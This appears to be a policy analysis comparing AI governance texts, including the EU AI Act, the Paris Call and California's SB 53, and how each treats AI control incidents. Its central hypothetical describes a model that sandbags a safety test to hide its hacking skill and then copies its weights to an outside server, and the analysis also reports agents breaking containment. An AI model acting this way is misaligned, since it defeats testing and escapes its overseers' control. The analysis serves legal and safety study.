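The French version of the EU AI Act changes the wording of a legal duty. Article 14, on "human oversight", is titled *contrôle humain*. This is a reasonable translation, since *contrôle* often means checking or inspection. The German version uses *Aufsicht*, which means supervision. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, and when they diverge, the Court of Justice looks at the purpose of the provision instead of choosing one language. A French company therefore cannot argue in its defence that inspection was enough, but it might not realise this from the French heading.

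The French word *contrôle* also blurs a distinction between diplomatic texts. The ministers at Seoul wrote of "human oversight", while China's account of the Shenzhen talks uses the phrase "always under human control". The second sounds considerably stronger in English. But *contrôle humain*, the French AI Act's term for "human oversight", would also be the obvious translation of "human control", so a French official could think that Beijing had proposed what the Act already requires.

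Some English sentences are hard to translate because they use "control" in two senses. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly at its eightieth session called for "human control and oversight" over the "command, control and communications systems" of nuclear weapons. The first "control" means people's authority over machines, while the second is part of a fixed military term for the network through which commanders direct their forces. A translator who used *contrôle* for both "control" and "oversight" would repeat the word in the first phrase and would still have to translate the military term.

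In Russian, the same word can mean both governance and control. Kommersant calls the subject of the November draft *upravlenie* of artificial intelligence, which is a normal translation of "governance" but also the word for steering a car or operating a machine. Context usually makes the meaning clear, and a UN diplomat is unlikely to misunderstand it. In a short phrase without context, though, readers could confuse governing AI through institutions with controlling an AI system.

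These examples show which words translators chose or would find natural, but they do not show that any government misunderstood what it signed. Most negotiators work with the English text, so mistranslation is more likely to affect people who later apply or report on a document than the people who wrote it.

### Which causes the record supports

The influence of older agendas is the best documented cause. The Assembly had tied the Dialogue to sustainable development and digital divides long before the panel reported, and the co-chairs' areas of convergence follow that agenda closely. Compression also played a part, since 175 words can't cover most of two days of discussion. But it doesn't explain why the co-chairs left out control and deception in particular, since they had room to call for strengthened international cooperation twice.

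The host's priorities explain much of what the New Delhi declaration covers, but they explain less about why it uses "secure" instead of "safe". A host that cared mainly about development could easily have kept "safe", which the Assembly had already adopted by consensus. American reluctance would explain the choice, but so would habit or an Indian drafter's guess about what the United States would sign. The drafts from before 10 February might settle the question, especially if they include delegations' comments.

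Outsiders suggest deliberate vagueness more readily than any other explanation, but it has the least direct support. Establishing it would require a draft with a precise term, a later draft with a vaguer one, and some sign that the negotiators made the change so that both sides could sign. None of the public drafts provides this. The available draft of resolution 78/265 comes from too late in the negotiations to help, and there is no public sequence of drafts for the "issues of control" at Bletchley or the phrase "meaningful human oversight" at Seoul.

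## What each wording requires when an incident occurs

We can apply a vague term to an incident and see what it requires anyone to do, even though we seldom know why negotiators chose it. This depends on how strong the commitment is and how lawyers would interpret its wording.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures the legal strength of a commitment on three scales. Obligation is how far the commitment legally binds those who made it. Precision is how clearly it describes what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply it.

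A commitment can be strong on one scale and weak on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but its parties gave almost no authority to anyone else. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement between East and West on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not legally binding.

A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who usually travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would not slow them down, but an instruction to drive slowly might.

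A vague rule can also work well if somebody has the authority to interpret it. American courts have spent more than a century working out what the Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" covers. Few international agreements have a comparable court, so the parties mostly interpret vague terms themselves, including terms meant to limit their own conduct. The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission can decide that a developer took too long. The Paris Call refers to sharing "timely information", which is about as vague, but each signatory decides what is timely.

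### When a treaty term has a technical meaning

Villiger's *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2009) quotes Article 31, the convention's general rule for reading treaties. The reader must act in good faith and give words their "ordinary meaning" in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and any annexes.

Under the article's fourth paragraph, a term has a special meaning only if the parties intended it. A definition in the treaty is the clearest evidence of that intention. *Interpretation Applying the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* gives the example of the word "treaty", which has a special meaning in the Vienna Convention because Article 2 defines it.

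If a text doesn't define a term, whoever claims a special meaning has to prove it. In a 1933 case, Norway argued that "Greenland" in old Danish laws meant only the colonised part of the west coast. The Permanent Court of International Justice took the ordinary meaning to be the whole island, as shown on maps, and held that Norway had not proved otherwise. The case is older than the Vienna Convention, but lawyers still cite it on this point.

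AI researchers could easily find themselves in Norway's position, having to show that the parties to a treaty meant something more specific than a word's ordinary meaning. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" but does not define oversight. A researcher might want the word to include the ability to stop a system that resists. Its ordinary meaning is much broader, and a state with inspectors and a complaints office could reasonably claim to have oversight. Sometimes, though, the context makes a technical meaning the ordinary one. In a treaty on AI models, for example, "weights" would ordinarily mean a model's learned parameters.

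The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers only treaties between states, but courts regard its Article 31 as customary law, so that article also applies to agreements between states and other subjects of international law, such as the EU. Article 31 does not govern declarations, General Assembly resolutions or company promises. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that the Vienna rules may offer guidance on interpreting Security Council resolutions, but that other factors also matter because the Council produces its texts differently. European and Californian courts interpret statutes by their own rules, although they also start from definitions and ordinary meaning. Article 31 therefore directly governs only one of the eight texts compared below, the Council of Europe's convention.

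### A model that escapes for two days

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell it in the EU. The company has signed the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the EU Code of Practice. In a test before release, the model hides its skill at breaking into computer systems and scores low, so the company monitors it only lightly. The model then copies its weights to a rented server outside its permitted environment and runs there.

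The company notices the escape immediately, on day 0, and deletes the copy on day 2. Nobody is hurt. On day 20 its researchers establish that the model failed the test deliberately.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does the event fall under its terms? | Who must act, and by when | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Not binding | Yes, if the cause was misalignment | Nobody | Nothing |
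| Resolution 78/265 | Recommendation to states | Only loosely | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul company commitments | Voluntary | If the hidden skill crosses the company's own threshold | The company should follow its own plan; no deadline | Criticism |
| Paris Call | Not binding | Yes, as an "AI control incident" | Nobody in particular; information should be "timely" | Criticism |
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force in late October | Probably not | Nobody yet; later the states that ratify | Nothing yet |
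| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Probably not as a "serious incident", because there was no serious harm | No report due; the company must still protect the model | For failing to protect it, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Probably, as self-exfiltration | The company reports to the EU's AI Office within five days | It becomes harder to show compliance with the Act |
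| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only as deception, if it shows increased catastrophic risk | The company reports to the state within 15 days of discovery | Up to $1 million per violation |

The phrase "unintended issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration is broad enough to cover this escape, but the governments did not promise to act on any particular incident. Resolution 78/265 fits the escape less well. It encourages testing before deployment, and the company did test, but the test failed to reveal the skill.

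The Paris Call is the closest fit among the voluntary texts. In the version published by the Élysée, the signatories stress the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in areas that include incident reporting. But for control incidents, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They don't define "AI control incident".

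Developers who signed the Paris Call made a firmer promise about shutdown. In the Dutch government's copy of the text, they commit to fail-safe mechanisms for "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. A copy of a model running on an outside server is arguably no longer within the developer's control, so the promise, read literally, excludes the case where people need it most. The signatories probably did not intend this, but they gave nobody the authority to reject that reading.

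Under the Seoul commitments, the company should follow its own plan if the model's risk reaches a threshold that the company chose. It also promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights and to "work toward information sharing", but the commitments do not specify who should receive the information or when.

### The treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe's convention is the only text in the table designed to bind states under international law. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but the EU is a separate organisation, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October, including the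 United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but still only one ratification. If four more parties ratified before the end of December, including three member states, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Even then, it would do little about this incident. It mostly excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its duties fall on states, which report to each other on how they have applied it, and it sets no deadline for companies to report an incident.

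States can choose how to apply the convention to companies. The EU declared that it will do so through the AI Act, so a company operating there will find its duties in the Act. Norway declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, but did not name a law. The convention could therefore have quite different effects on two companies with identical incidents.

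### Five days in Brussels, fifteen in Sacramento

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The escape caused none of these, so the Act probably does not require a report. The company may still have broken its separate duty to give the model adequate cybersecurity protection.

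The company could object that the Act does not apply at all, because it exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market. However, under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, and providers are expected under the Act to manage systemic risks throughout it. The objection would be stronger if the company had never planned to sell the model.

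The Code of Practice is stricter on reporting than the Act it supports. Signatories promise to submit an initial report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that ignored these commitments could not be fined for breaking the Code, but it would have to find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

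In the California definition, as quoted by the State Assembly, an escape of weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury, so only the clause on deception could apply here. The model deceived its developer and so avoided closer monitoring, in a test that was not designed to provoke deception. The clause also requires the episode to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first, and it has an interest in deciding that the risk has not increased.

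If the company decides that the event qualifies, it must notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. The company discovered the escape on day 0 but the deception only on day 20, so a lawyer could argue that the report is due on day 15 or on day 35. By either date, the EU's AI Office should already have received an initial report.

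A report to California might not reach anyone else, because these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The state is allowed to share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the firm's summary doesn't mention sharing them with foreign governments. Other signatories of the Paris Call might hear of the escape only if the company told them.

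A 2026 incident suggests that California interprets SB 53's reporting threshold narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that this did not meet the threshold. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours if an escape of model weights demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047.

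OpenAI also wanted SB 53 strengthened, although it had originally opposed the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois also include incident reporting, and New York's gives developers 72 hours to report.

California can still investigate an event that nobody had to report. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) describes such an inquiry. But the Hugging Face hack had an outside victim who could report it. In the invented case, only the developer's staff would know, so the state would probably depend on a whistleblower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists stronger whistleblower protections among the law's provisions.

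The company's own safety framework could also create a duty, because SB 53 penalises large developers that violate their frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so. If the invented company had promised such an assessment before using a model internally and then skipped it, California could fine it even if the escape itself was not reportable.

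### Changing one fact at a time

Each column of the next table changes one fact. In the first, the company used 5 × 10^25 operations to train the model. In the second, the model hides nothing from its testers, but during its two days outside it misleads voters by posting fake recordings of a candidate. In the third, the model makes further copies of itself that nobody finds.

| Text | Less computing power | Content that misled voters | Control never regained |
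|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, resolution 78/265, Seoul, Paris Call | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |
| Council of Europe convention | No duty yet | Much closer to its subject, but no duty yet | No duty yet |
| EU AI Act | No change, because the model is above 10^25 | A report may be due if fundamental rights are affected | No report until serious harm occurs |
| EU Code of Practice | No change | Still five days, because of the copied weights | Further reports at least every four weeks |
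| SB 53 | No report, because this is not a frontier model | No report, because the model did not deceive its developer | A report is more likely, and sooner if there is imminent danger |

If a model with the same skill escaped in the same way but had been trained with less computing power, the answer would change only in California, because the state defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

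In the case of the voters, neither SB 53 nor the Council of Europe's convention imposes a duty, but for different reasons. SB 53 is binding, but its clause on deception concerns developers, not voters. The convention clearly covers the event, because it requires states to protect democratic processes and people's ability to form opinions freely, but it does not bind anyone yet. Amending a definition in SB 53 would solve the first problem, and ratifying the convention would at least begin to solve the second. Under the Bletchley Declaration, the change of facts moves the event from control to "deceptive content", but the Declaration requires no action under either heading.

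The strangest result is in the last column, where even a permanent loss of control is not reportable as such in California if nobody is hurt. The clause on deception would probably require a report, because the company would find it much harder to deny that catastrophic risk had increased. If the model had escaped without deceiving anyone, that clause would not apply either. The Paris signatories would no doubt regard a permanent escape as a serious control incident, but the Call is not binding, so even a better definition of that term would not create a duty.

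### Whether vague wording leads to precise rules

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states, firms and activists often prefer less precise or less binding commitments, and that these have advantages. A government that does not yet know how burdensome a rule will be can accept a loose one now and learn from experience. Soft commitments can also influence what others expect of a government, which makes it more awkward for that government to oppose a stricter rule later.

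The safety frameworks promised at Seoul offer some support for this. They were voluntary in May 2024, but by January 2026 California could fine a large developer for violating its own framework. It is hard to know how much of this change came from Seoul, because state senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, which also required safety plans, three months before the summit.

The main objection is that a company can keep a vague promise without changing what it does. After the two-day escape, the hypothetical company could truthfully say it has a safety framework, a shutdown mechanism and a programme for sharing information with other developers. This would fit the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call even if no government had heard about the escape. Abbott and colleagues observe that some treaty provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance.

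International law has examples of both outcomes. In the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, states promised little more than "appropriate measures". Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 they decided to phase them out completely. They later added a procedure for states that fell behind.

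Article VI of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons calls for negotiations "in good faith on effective measures" towards ending the nuclear arms race and disarmament. It sets no numbers or deadline, and the parties have never added binding ones. The nuclear powers can point to past cuts in their arsenals as compliance, while other states point to the weapons that remain. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom at the International Court of Justice over this article. The court dismissed the case in 2016 without deciding whether the United Kingdom had complied, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

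Both treaties were vague, so vagueness alone cannot explain the difference. When the ozone negotiators adopted the convention, they also called for talks on a protocol, to be completed if possible in 1987. News of the Antarctic ozone hole came two months later, and industry soon had reason to expect substitutes for the chemicals. States could also measure progress in tonnes. The nuclear powers, by contrast, would have had to give up weapons they thought their survival depended on.

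Reporting AI incidents seems closer to the ozone case, because it demands little of a developer and an outsider can check whether a report arrived on time. But most of the non-binding texts have no planned next step. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* points out that resolution 78/265 set up no process for drafting a binding instrument. The Paris signatories mention aligning "on incident classification", which could lead to a common list of reportable events, but they set no date for aligning.

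Writing more precise rules also requires evidence about what goes wrong. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's flexible approach because they expect it to generate such evidence, and add that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If a model escapes for two days and its developer does not have to report it, legislators learn nothing from the incident. Requiring developers to report whenever a model's weights leave their permitted environment would fix this without requiring agreement on what "loss of control" means.
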